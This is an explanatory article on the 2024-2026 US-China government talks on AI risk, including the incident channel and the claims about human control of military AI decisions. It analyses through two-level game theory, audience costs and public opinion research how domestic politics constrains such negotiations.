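# Keeping government talks on AI risk open between rival states under domestic pressure

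## Talks on AI risk between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their governments compete for a lead in the technology, which they treat as a matter of national security. But some of its dangers threaten both countries. Criminals can use a powerful model to break into banks or hospitals in either country, whoever built the model, and a commander who misreads an automated action by the other side's forces could start a war that neither government wants. Officials of the two countries first met to discuss such risks in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. As far as the public record shows, they next did so in September 2026, under President Donald Trump.

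Both governments answer to audiences that distrust the other country. Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a White House memo that Chinese organisations were stealing American companies' frontier AI on an industrial scale. Two days before the president landed, prosecutors made public charges that the mayor of a Californian city had worked illegally for the Chinese government (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). In July, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks out of fear, because China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected more American controls on Chinese AI whatever came of the talks (Asia Times, 2026). An American official who proposes a meeting therefore has to explain why he is sitting down with people his own government accuses of theft, and his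 Chinese counterpart has to explain why the offer is not a trick.

Much of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from readouts, the accounts each government publishes afterwards. The American and Chinese readouts of the same meeting often differ, and on some points only one government has published anything.

### Four kinds of channel

A channel is any standing arrangement through which two governments exchange messages or meet. The talks on AI risk use four kinds of channel, whose participants have very different powers.

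| Channel | Who takes part | How often | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | The two presidents, with a few ministers | Irregularly; three times between May and November 2026 | They can commit their governments and can create or close the other official channels |
| Officials' dialogue | Ministers, or diplomats and specialists below them | In scheduled rounds, months or years apart | They can exchange views and draft texts, but need their leaders' approval for any commitment |
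| Incident channel | Named staff at both ends | No schedule; staff open it when something dangerous happens | Nothing; they pass a warning to people who can act on it |
| Unofficial dialogue | Scholars, scientists and former officials | As often as the hosts can arrange and fund it | Nothing binding; they can test ideas and report them to officials |

Diplomats call unofficial talks Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials also attend. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial dialogue on AI and security in 2019, years before the two governments held their own. Its participants can raise ideas that a serving official could not mention without seeming to make an official offer.

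An incident channel needs a dialogue between officials to set the notification threshold, which is how serious an event must be before one government has to report it to the other. Without a threshold, the staff at either end will not know when to send a warning. The dialogue depends on the summits, because the presidents have had to order it each time.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. All three were senior officials below the rank of minister. American officials said beforehand that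 they expected no agreement.

The two governments published separate readouts of the meeting and no joint text, and each in effect told its own public that it had used the meeting to complain. The White House described a candid and constructive exchange about how each country approaches AI safety, and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive, but it recorded a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry and asked that the United Nations serve as the main channel for governing the technology.

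Neither readout gave a date for another round. In August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan visited Beijing, the Chinese side wrote that a second round would follow at an appropriate time. There is no public sign that the second round took place.

The firmest result of the Biden years came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima alongside the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. Both governments included the statement on nuclear weapons in their own readouts of the meeting, which makes it harder for either to deny later.

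The sentence changed little for the United States, because the Pentagon had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that a human would stay "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment was new for China. Still, the sentence covers only the decision to fire. A government could let AI systems interpret radar data, judge whether an attack is under way and recommend a response within minutes, and still claim to have kept its word so long as a person gave the order. The presidents set up no means of checking compliance and named no officials to work out the details, and Biden left office two months later.

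### A second start under Trump

Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. His administration spoke of AI chiefly as a race and called its July 2025 policy plan *Winning the Race*. Neither government announced a round of AI talks that year. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the Chinese readout listed AI among several fields for possible cooperation, but no AI dialogue followed at the time. The two governments did establish a series of trade consultations in 2025, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, which eventually came to include the AI talks.

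Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the presidents would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn, and that each country would support the other as host of a major summit later in the year. Ten days after the visit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. American specialists were more doubtful. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of their comments, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the channels the two governments had just announced.

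More than two months later, on 21 July, Reuters reported that the governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times, managing the risks of frontier models and protecting intellectual property would top the agenda of the September summit. The governments would therefore discuss a risk they shared at the same meeting as the American complaint about intellectual property theft.

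The officials met in New York in the days before Xi's state visit, during the eighth round of the trade consultations. Euronews reported in *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) that they discussed a line for communicating about AI on Sunday, 20 September. The state news agency Xinhua's account, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the wider economic talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. The Taiwanese daily UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the AI session themselves, and that they agreed to create a special line for major AI incidents and to meet again in the fourth quarter.

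Four days later He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats had already held a first round of AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. According to a report of his briefing in the state-run Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), he discussed tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, but did not give an agenda for the AI dialogue or name those present.

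The AI talks benefited from moving to the trade negotiators, because a vice premier and a cabinet secretary can reach their presidents in a way that Chhabra and Yang could not, and trade requires them to meet often. But the same two people are also bargaining over tariffs and soybeans, so a trade dispute could now derail the AI talks. That was less likely when diplomats and national security staff ran them separately. Neither government has said which technical specialists, if any, attended the New York meeting.

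### The Washington summit of September 2026

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the night of the 25th, the White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the fact sheet's two main items on AI. The governments would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use it.

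China published its own list of outcomes on the Saturday. Xinhua's text, which Global Times ran as *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), provides for a "China-US AI dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and for a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Apart from the name, the two governments described the same package within a day of each other, which was more written agreement than the Geneva meeting had produced.

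The package was also very short. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other, and the announcement listed no contacts. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though the analysts it cited valued the working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. The presidents had given their officials permission to negotiate, with a deadline about two months away.

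On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, a position it had also taken in Geneva. He added that China was willing to keep up exchanges "through inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese diplomats had also called the Geneva round an "inter-governmental dialogue", while American officials have presented the 2026 talks as new. The Chinese government can therefore tell its public that it has been consistent, and the Trump administration does not have to defend an idea of Biden's.

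The two countries' armed forces hold separate talks. China announced in its September release that the militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, and a working group on the subject first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Karras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, represented the American side and Senior Colonel Wang Wei the Chinese, according to UA.News in *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. The Pentagon disclosed no specific agreements. Nothing public shows that the group discussed AI, although a military accident involving AI would concern it as much as the Treasury.

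### Bessent's speech in New York

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of the dialogue's purpose. He was speaking at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries, so his audience was friendlier than Congress would have been. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke and called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture.

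In the speech, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from possible risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that a direct channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to go further than the September announcements by sharing their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV reported in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that he planned to prioritize superintelligence in talks with Chinese officials at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen the following week.

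Talks about testing before release demand more of each side than an incident line, which may need only one message to give a warning. To be useful, they require each side to reveal something about what its models can do and how its evaluators find out. The Chinese list of September outcomes includes no such exchange, and Bessent spoke of an expectation, which doesn't commit China to anything. Outside government, Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese business publication Caixin, that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

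A week after the speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. It was their third meeting of the year. Trump's party had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, the United States had placed new limits on Chinese access to AI chips three days earlier, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Even so, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting. George Chen, a consultant interviewed for the article, thought farm trade would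 be easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help Trump in agricultural states. No comparable group of voters would gain immediately from a deal on AI.

The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), had one sentence on AI risk. Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. In that account, he referred to AI in general and made no specific reference to weapons or military command.

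Only Bessent made the more specific claim. On 20 November, back in the United States, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. In the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Reuters reported both remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published in The Straits Times.

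Those are two different rules. If an officer approves an attack by several hundred drones, and the drones then choose their own targets for an hour, the attack satisfies the second rule because a human launched it. It breaks the first because the machines made military decisions in which no human took part. The second rule also does not define a "major" operation. And "involved" is weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi had used in Lima, because a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved but may not be in control.

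| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or only major operations, depending on which of Bessent's sentences one follows |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement |
| Published form | A sentence in both governments' readouts | Bessent's remarks on American television |
| Means of checking | None announced | None announced |

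If the first wording is right, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima one, because most military uses of AI have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But there is much less evidence for it. VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's report but does not confirm it. For now it is safer to call this an understanding described by one participant than an agreement between two states.

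The missing definitions also have military consequences. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he welcomed the principle, but warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He added that the Chinese military has sought AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Requiring a human at each step slows both decisions and actions, and American forces are also tempted to use AI for speed.

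At a White House briefing the same day, Trump made a broader claim, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a public radio report carried by KJZZ, called this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or give a timetable. He has also declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported, and has not explained how joint guardrails would differ from such regulation.

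### The round due in November

The Washington summit had left the officials one task with a date, which was to hold the next round of the dialogue. The White House gave the timing as "by November", the Chinese government as November, and UDN's account of the New York talks as the fourth quarter, which would allow for December.

Shortly after the Shenzhen summit, UDN, the only outlet to give an exact date, reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. It wrote that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism and that the two teams had met several times, online and in person, to settle the agenda, participants and topics. On 24 November, Caixin still described the round as set for that month. No public report or readout found so far confirms that the round took place. It may have been held quietly, postponed briefly or cancelled.

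Bessent is the lead American official for relations with China and worked with He Lifeng to create the dialogue, according to the Bloomberg report *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, published in Mint. The presidents expect to meet again in December, when Trump hosts the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027.

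## How domestic politics limits what negotiators can agree

When Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI, each has to reach terms with the other and then with people at home. Bessent needs Trump's approval, and Trump has to reckon with Congress, the security agencies and the companies that build frontier models. He Lifeng needs Xi's approval and the cooperation of ministries with interests of their own. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at the first level, and the people each negotiator depends on decide whether to accept the result at the second.

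Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic decision to accept or reject an agreement, not only a vote in parliament. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending, and labour unions refuse the cooperation needed to make the cuts, ratification has failed. A negotiator's win-set is the range of agreements that their side would ratify if the only alternative were no agreement. Two governments can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

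### A worked example

Suppose governments A and B are negotiating what share of serious AI incidents each must report to the other, and that the share must be the same for both. A's legislature worries about revealing weaknesses and will accept at most 60 per cent (the numbers here are invented). B's leaders see no point in an arrangement that covers less than 40 per cent. Both sides could therefore accept any share from 40 to 60 per cent.

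Then newspapers in A report that B's agents have stolen code from an AI laboratory, and A's legislature lowers its ceiling to 35 per cent. No value of x now satisfies both sides, even though neither government has changed its view of AI's dangers or the value of warnings, and both negotiators may still prefer 50 per cent to nothing.

A milder scandal would have helped A's negotiator. If it had lowered the ceiling only to 45, any deal would have had to lie between 40 and 45, close to what A wanted. Negotiators know this, so they like to complain about their legislatures. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The tactic is risky because neither side knows the other's limits exactly. B may mistake a real ceiling of 45 for a bluff and hold out for 55, or A may exaggerate its difficulties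 until B gives up on a deal.

After the bigger scandal, the negotiators can still try changing what a report contains. Suppose the original plan required technical details of the model involved, which A's legislators feared handing over. If a report gives only the time, the kind of event and the systems in danger, they might accept reporting up to 70 per cent of incidents. B learns less from each report, so it might now want at least 50 per cent covered. Both sides could then accept a figure between 50 and 70 per cent. But if B had cared mainly about the technical details, it might have asked for 80 per cent or refused a deal. Narrowing a promise works when the part removed matters a great deal to the objectors on one side and little to the other side.

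In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents but published no terms for it. This gave legislators little to object to, but it also meant that neither government had much it could rely on.

A government may still fail to carry out an agreement after signing it. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, when a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, when it cannot get its own side to carry the promise out. A defects voluntarily if it conceals an incident to protect its reputation, and involuntarily if its officials want to report the incident but the legislature has banned them from sharing the information. B sees the same silence in both cases, and A has an obvious reason to blame the legislature. Small win-sets make involuntary defection more likely, since a deal that only just passes at home is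 easily undone there.

### Who loses if there is no deal

People at home compare an agreement with having no agreement, so they will accept more if they would lose more without one. Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries to make fewer international agreements and drive harder bargains, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. The United States and China both fit that description. AI talks also lack a group of voters like the farmers who gain from trade deals, because the people an agreement would protect, such as patients at a hospital that a future AI incident would shut down, don't know in advance that they would be affected.

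Divided opinion at home can help a negotiator. Suppose 45 per cent of a legislature would approve joint testing of models but would rather have no agreement than an incident line. Another 45 per cent would approve the line but not joint testing, and the last 10 per cent would accept either. Each proposal would beat no agreement by 55 per cent to 45, so the negotiator could offer two deals abroad. If 90 per cent supported the line and rejected joint testing, the negotiator could offer only the line. On some questions, though, nearly all legislators want the same thing and disagree only about how much risk to take to get it. Incident reporting looks like such a question, since hardly anyone in Washington will complain that China has revealed too much. Chip exports divide opinion in a way that is more useful to a negotiator, because the companies that sell chips and the officials who want to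 restrict them have opposite interests.

Negotiators can also combine several issues in one deal. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. All three leaders faced strong opposition at home. According to Putnam, the deal worked because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and let others push him into a policy he privately favoured. American negotiators sometimes invited their counterparts to press them harder about oil.

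The AI talks now take place within trade consultations, so negotiators could combine AI measures with trade terms. A senator from a farming state who has no view on AI incident lines may accept one as part of a package that also increases soybean exports.

### Public threats and promises

Leaders can shrink their own win-sets by what they say in public. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public commitment and then backs down incurs an audience cost, a loss of support from people who think he has damaged the country's honour or his own credibility. Fearon was writing about military crises, in which a rival who sees that a leader would lose support by retreating has some reason to believe his threat. In talks, the same commitment can make compromise harder. A president who has sworn never to give Beijing information about American models will have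 trouble justifying even a warning that one of them has escaped its developer's control.

Some survey evidence supports this idea. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that American presidents can control the size of these political costs before fighting begins, and can make them large enough to give a president an incentive to fight a war he will not win. They also found that approval was highest when the foreign state made a concession. That preference makes talks between rivals harder, because the concession that most helps one leader at home embarrasses the other. It also helps explain the complaints in both Geneva readouts.

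Hostile language from abroad can do similar damage. *A Preference for War*, a survey experiment by Gottfried and Trager, found that aggressive rhetoric by a foreign leader lowered the value of compromise to leaders at home and raised the approval they could expect from war. Respondents also favoured equal divisions of a disputed good. An AI deal that imposes the same duty on both sides may therefore be easier to defend than a cleverer deal that gives them different duties, even when the equal duty burdens one side more.

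Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected in 2011 that leaders seldom face audience costs in practice. They looked at historical crises and argued that leaders prefer vague threats, which leave them room to retreat, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. Their findings and the survey results could both be right, because a survey can present a clear threat followed by a clear retreat, whereas most politicians are careful to avoid both.

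The public record of the AI talks fits Snyder and Borghard's argument better. Trump has opposed "globalist regulation" and promised "joint guardrails", and because he has defined neither, he can claim to have kept his word whatever he signs. He would also face almost no political penalty for abandoning the guardrails. Audience costs become a serious obstacle only once a leader has named a precise condition, such as refusing to hold talks until the other side lifts a particular restriction.

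### Why hawks can talk more cheaply

Voters know less about a rival state than their leaders do, so they have to guess why a leader wants to talk. When a dove proposes talks, voters can't tell whether he has good information that the rival is ready to cooperate or simply likes talks. A hawk dislikes talks, so if he proposes them, voters can infer that he has a good reason. Political scientists call this argument "Nixon to China", after Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who went to Beijing in 1972.

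*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) uses survey experiments to test whether a leader's reputation as a hawk or a dove affects how the public responds to conciliation. The researchers questioned 1,200 American adults in April and May 2017 about an imaginary President Richards in 2027 (Mattes and Weeks 2018). At random, some respondents read that Richards was a hawk and others that he was a dove, and the researchers varied his party separately. In the scenario, relations with China were tense, and both countries had interests in the Arctic. Half the respondents then read that Richards had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the rest read that he had left things as they were.

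Compared with doing nothing, the conciliatory gesture raised disapproval of the dovish president by 35.4 percentage points and of the hawkish president by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both presidents lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval, while the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate.

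Talks about AI incidents give away much less than the Arctic withdrawal, which was a real military concession. The political penalties for holding them should therefore be smaller, though the experiment does not show by how much. The researchers also told respondents which kind of president they had, whereas real voters have to judge for themselves while rival politicians try to influence them. In 2018 the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz doubted that Trump had a hawk's advantage in his talks with North Korea. On China, Responsible Statecraft's *Trump vs. his China hawks* describes criticism of Trump from some congressional Republicans and from Matthew Pottinger, an architect of his first-term China policy, who called some of Trump's decisions "baffling". If enough recognised hawks say that Trump has gone soft, he loses the reputation that kept the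 political penalties for talks low.

Hawks also have an advantage at elections. Friedman (2022) found that American voters associate hawkish foreign policy with strong leadership, even after he accounted for how closely a candidate's policies matched the voter's own. A candidate may therefore benefit from attacking talks with China, even among voters who would like the talks to continue.

Public support for reconciliation also depends on the other country's leader. Mattes and Weeks ran a follow-up with 1,455 American respondents in November 2019, described in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). People disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not trust him to keep his side of the bargain. Trump's reputation may help him win public support for an arrangement with China, but Xi's probably makes that harder for any American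 president.

### The price a dove pays

Doves do sometimes reach agreements with rivals. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argued that they can win approval at home but must pay more for it, usually by giving hawkish legislators something they want. They built a mathematical model of arms control in which each politician weighs military strength against everything else the country could spend its money on:

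U = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + n)

Here m is the share of resources that the politician's own country spends on its military, and n is the share the rival spends. The first term is what remains for civilian use. The fraction is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, and γ, which is high for hawks, measures how much the politician cares about winning it.

Suppose each country spends 20 per cent, and a proposed treaty would cut both to 10 per cent. The president is dovish, with γ = 0.45, and the senator whose vote decides the matter is more hawkish, with γ = 0.8. These values are again invented. The formula gives these results.

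| | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.05 |
| Deciding senator | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.167 |

The president does better with the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less on arms anyway. The senator gains only if the rival complies. She knows that this president would sign in either case, so she learns nothing about the rival from his signature. She has to estimate the chance of compliance herself, and with these numbers she should vote for the treaty only if her estimate is at least 25 per cent. A president who shared her preferences would sign only if he knew that the rival would comply, so she could vote yes simply because he had signed.

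Party rivalry makes it even harder for a dove to win support for a treaty. If the senator belongs to the other party and values a defeat for the president at 0.05, she will support a dove's treaty only if the chance of compliance is at least 62.5 per cent, but she would still support the hawk's.

A dovish president who wants a senator to support a treaty needs an endorsement from somebody she trusts. A few legislators specialise in defence and have much the same information as the president. If one of the more hawkish specialists endorses the treaty, the senator can trust his endorsement even when she knows the president gave him a concession on something else in return, provided he is hawkish enough that he would not have endorsed an unsafe treaty for that concession.

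Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties. Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, had little trouble getting their arms agreements with Moscow approved. Carter nearly won approval for the second strategic arms treaty by promising more defence spending, but a series of crises then worsened American views of the Soviet Union, and he could no longer offer enough to get it approved. Barack Obama got the New START treaty through the Senate by agreeing to a large modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Arms cuts negotiated by a dove can therefore come with increases elsewhere, so the overall reduction may be smaller than it looks.

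Most voters took no part in this bargaining. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, 83 per cent of Americans in a Pew survey had heard little or nothing about the treaty. A dovish president who wanted to keep up AI talks with China would likewise have to satisfy specialists in Congress before the wider public. In return for their support, those specialists might want tighter chip controls or more money for military AI. Either could reduce Beijing's goodwill toward the talks.

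### Domestic pressure in a one-party state

Ratification in Putnam's sense does not require democracy, so it can limit what China agrees to even though Xi faces no election and the legislature does not reject its leaders' agreements. One of Putnam's examples is Japan in 1930, where the prevailing reading of the constitution gave the armed forces a special say over the London Naval Treaty. In China, the party leadership, the military and the security ministries probably hold the equivalent power. An incident channel would need some of them to share information that they prefer to keep to themselves.

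Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argued that the hawk's advantage disappears in a dictatorship. The advantage depends on the audience knowing less than the leader, but a dictator's senior officials often know as much as he does, or are the people who inform him, so they don't need to rely on his reputation. How much the leader himself wants an agreement matters instead, and doves want one more. Goldfien therefore expected hawks to make peace more easily in democracies and doves in autocracies, and considered a hawk leading a democracy and a dove leading an autocracy the most promising pair.

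He found that pattern at the end of the Cold War, between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and in the peace that Menachem Begin of Israel made with Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the late 1970s. Begin's record as a hard-liner persuaded Israelis that his concessions were necessary, and 75 per cent of them supported the Camp David accords just before parliament voted. Sadat pressed on even though several of his foreign ministers and other top aides resigned during the peace process. Gorbachev's eagerness led Americans to like him, which also made Reagan's task easier. In 1987 twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably.

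These two successes were chosen because each paired a hawk with a dove, so they show how such a pairing can work but not how often it does. They also offer limited encouragement for the AI talks, because few people in Washington would call Xi a dove, and in Goldfien's scheme a hawk in an autocracy is a poor prospect for peace. But the scheme is about ending rivalry, and a warning line between governments that remain rivals is a far more modest goal.

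Research on China also suggests that public opinion matters there more than Goldfien allows. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has studied when Beijing permits nationalist protests. The authorities allowed street protests against the United States in 1999, after NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss argued that both decisions signaled Beijing's position to foreign governments. Protests are dangerous to allow because they may turn against the government and be hard for the police to end, so allowing them gives foreigners reason to believe that the government cannot easily compromise. Stopping them early shows that it wants to settle.

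Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) used two survey experiments to study what Chinese citizens disapprove of in their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, much as Fearon's argument would suggest. But they approved of vague threats that led to nothing, and they accepted restraint more readily when officials presented it as a step towards future success. In a survey experiment on a crisis over the islands that China and Japan both claim, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) also found that the government could reduce public disapproval of backing down with a well-chosen justification, such as an appeal to China's identity as a peaceful nation.

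The results suggest that the Chinese government has considerable freedom to act, so long as it avoids precise threats and controls how its actions are explained. Presenting the AI talks as a consistent policy helps it keep that freedom. Disputes over islands and the deaths of pilots also stir feelings that a telephone line for AI incidents does not. However, survey respondents in China may be careful about criticising their government, and none of these studies covered AI. For now, the officials who would have to give up information seem more likely to resist than the Chinese public.

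### Talks that need no vote

The US-China dialogue on AI has not aimed at a treaty so far, so the Senate has had nothing to vote on. That removes the highest obstacle in the American system, where 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. It also explains why Trump could create the dialogue at a summit without first persuading its critics.

An agreement that needs no formal vote still depends on informal ratification. Congress can refuse to fund an incident centre or forbid officials to share certain information with China. Private companies run most frontier models in the United States, so a government that wants to warn Beijing about an accident may depend on a company to report it first. If the company's lawyers advise silence, Beijing may never be warned. Because no single vote settles the matter, the people who can obstruct the arrangement get a new chance to do so each time there is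 something to report. In the worked example, a scandal after signature could still reduce the number of incidents A actually reports to zero.

Talks of this kind should be easy to start, since a meeting requires little and each government can describe it as it likes, but they should also be easy to stop because few voters would notice the loss. Visible cooperation by the rival could make them somewhat harder to stop. Han, summarising earlier research in a working paper, notes that citizens are more willing to support conciliation when the other side responds well to it. A Chinese warning that demonstrably helped an American bank would win the talks more support in Congress than another statement of principles.

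Low public attention protects talks only while it lasts. Putnam observed that when an issue becomes political, it draws in people who have little to lose if talks fail, and this shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. Diplomats therefore like to bargain in private. His example was the secret American dealings with Iran in the 1980s to trade arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but it collapsed as soon as the public found out.

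Trump's term ends in January 2029. A successor with a reputation for favouring accommodation would face more criticism at home for holding the same meetings with the same agenda. No treaty will oblige the new president to hold them.

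## Public opinion and public campaigns for talks

Public support may lead a president to hold talks even when no treaty requires them. In several polls in 2026, most Americans favoured working with China on the dangers of AI or put safety ahead of speed. It is less clear whether they would accept losing a lead in exchange, or vote against a politician who refused to talk. During the Cold War, campaigners against nuclear testing in the 1950s and for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s pressed American presidents to negotiate with Moscow, and talks followed both times.

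### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The most favourable poll result for talks came a week before Xi's visit to Washington. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), nearly 80 per cent of the registered voters polled said that working with China to reduce catastrophic threats was in the interest of American national security. YouGov surveyed 1,000 voters from 10 to 14 September for NTI and ReThink Media, which both had an interest in the result. NTI works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers and runs unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts, and ReThink Media helps advocacy groups with publicity.

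China Review News Agency (2026), a Hong Kong outlet, gave fuller results in *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作*. Asked to choose between working with China to reduce AI risks and winning the AI race as soon as possible, 85 per cent of respondents chose working with China. Support for cooperation was higher among Democrats, but about three-quarters of Republicans also supported it. Only 34 per cent of respondents thought the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development. The share was 46 per cent among voters aged 65 and over and 15 per cent among those under 30.

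These questions made it easy to say yes. The national security question covered nuclear risks, AI and bioterrorism together, so a voter who feared only nuclear war could agree with it. The AI question combined cooperation with managing risks responsibly in one option, which few people would reject. Support was also almost the same for engaging China to prevent a nuclear arms race (83 per cent) and for shared safety rules on engineered pathogens (82 per cent). Respondents probably favour cooperating against any grave danger, and may have no firm opinion about AI talks in particular.

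YouGov had surveyed another 1,000 Americans in early May for American Compass, a think tank that wants tighter controls on chip exports. Its *Disfavored Nation* (2026) found that Americans saw China as a rival or adversary, not as an ally or potential partner. This finding and the NTI poll could both be accurate, since a person can regard a country as an adversary and still want to work with it on one danger. But each sponsor got figures that helped its own campaign.

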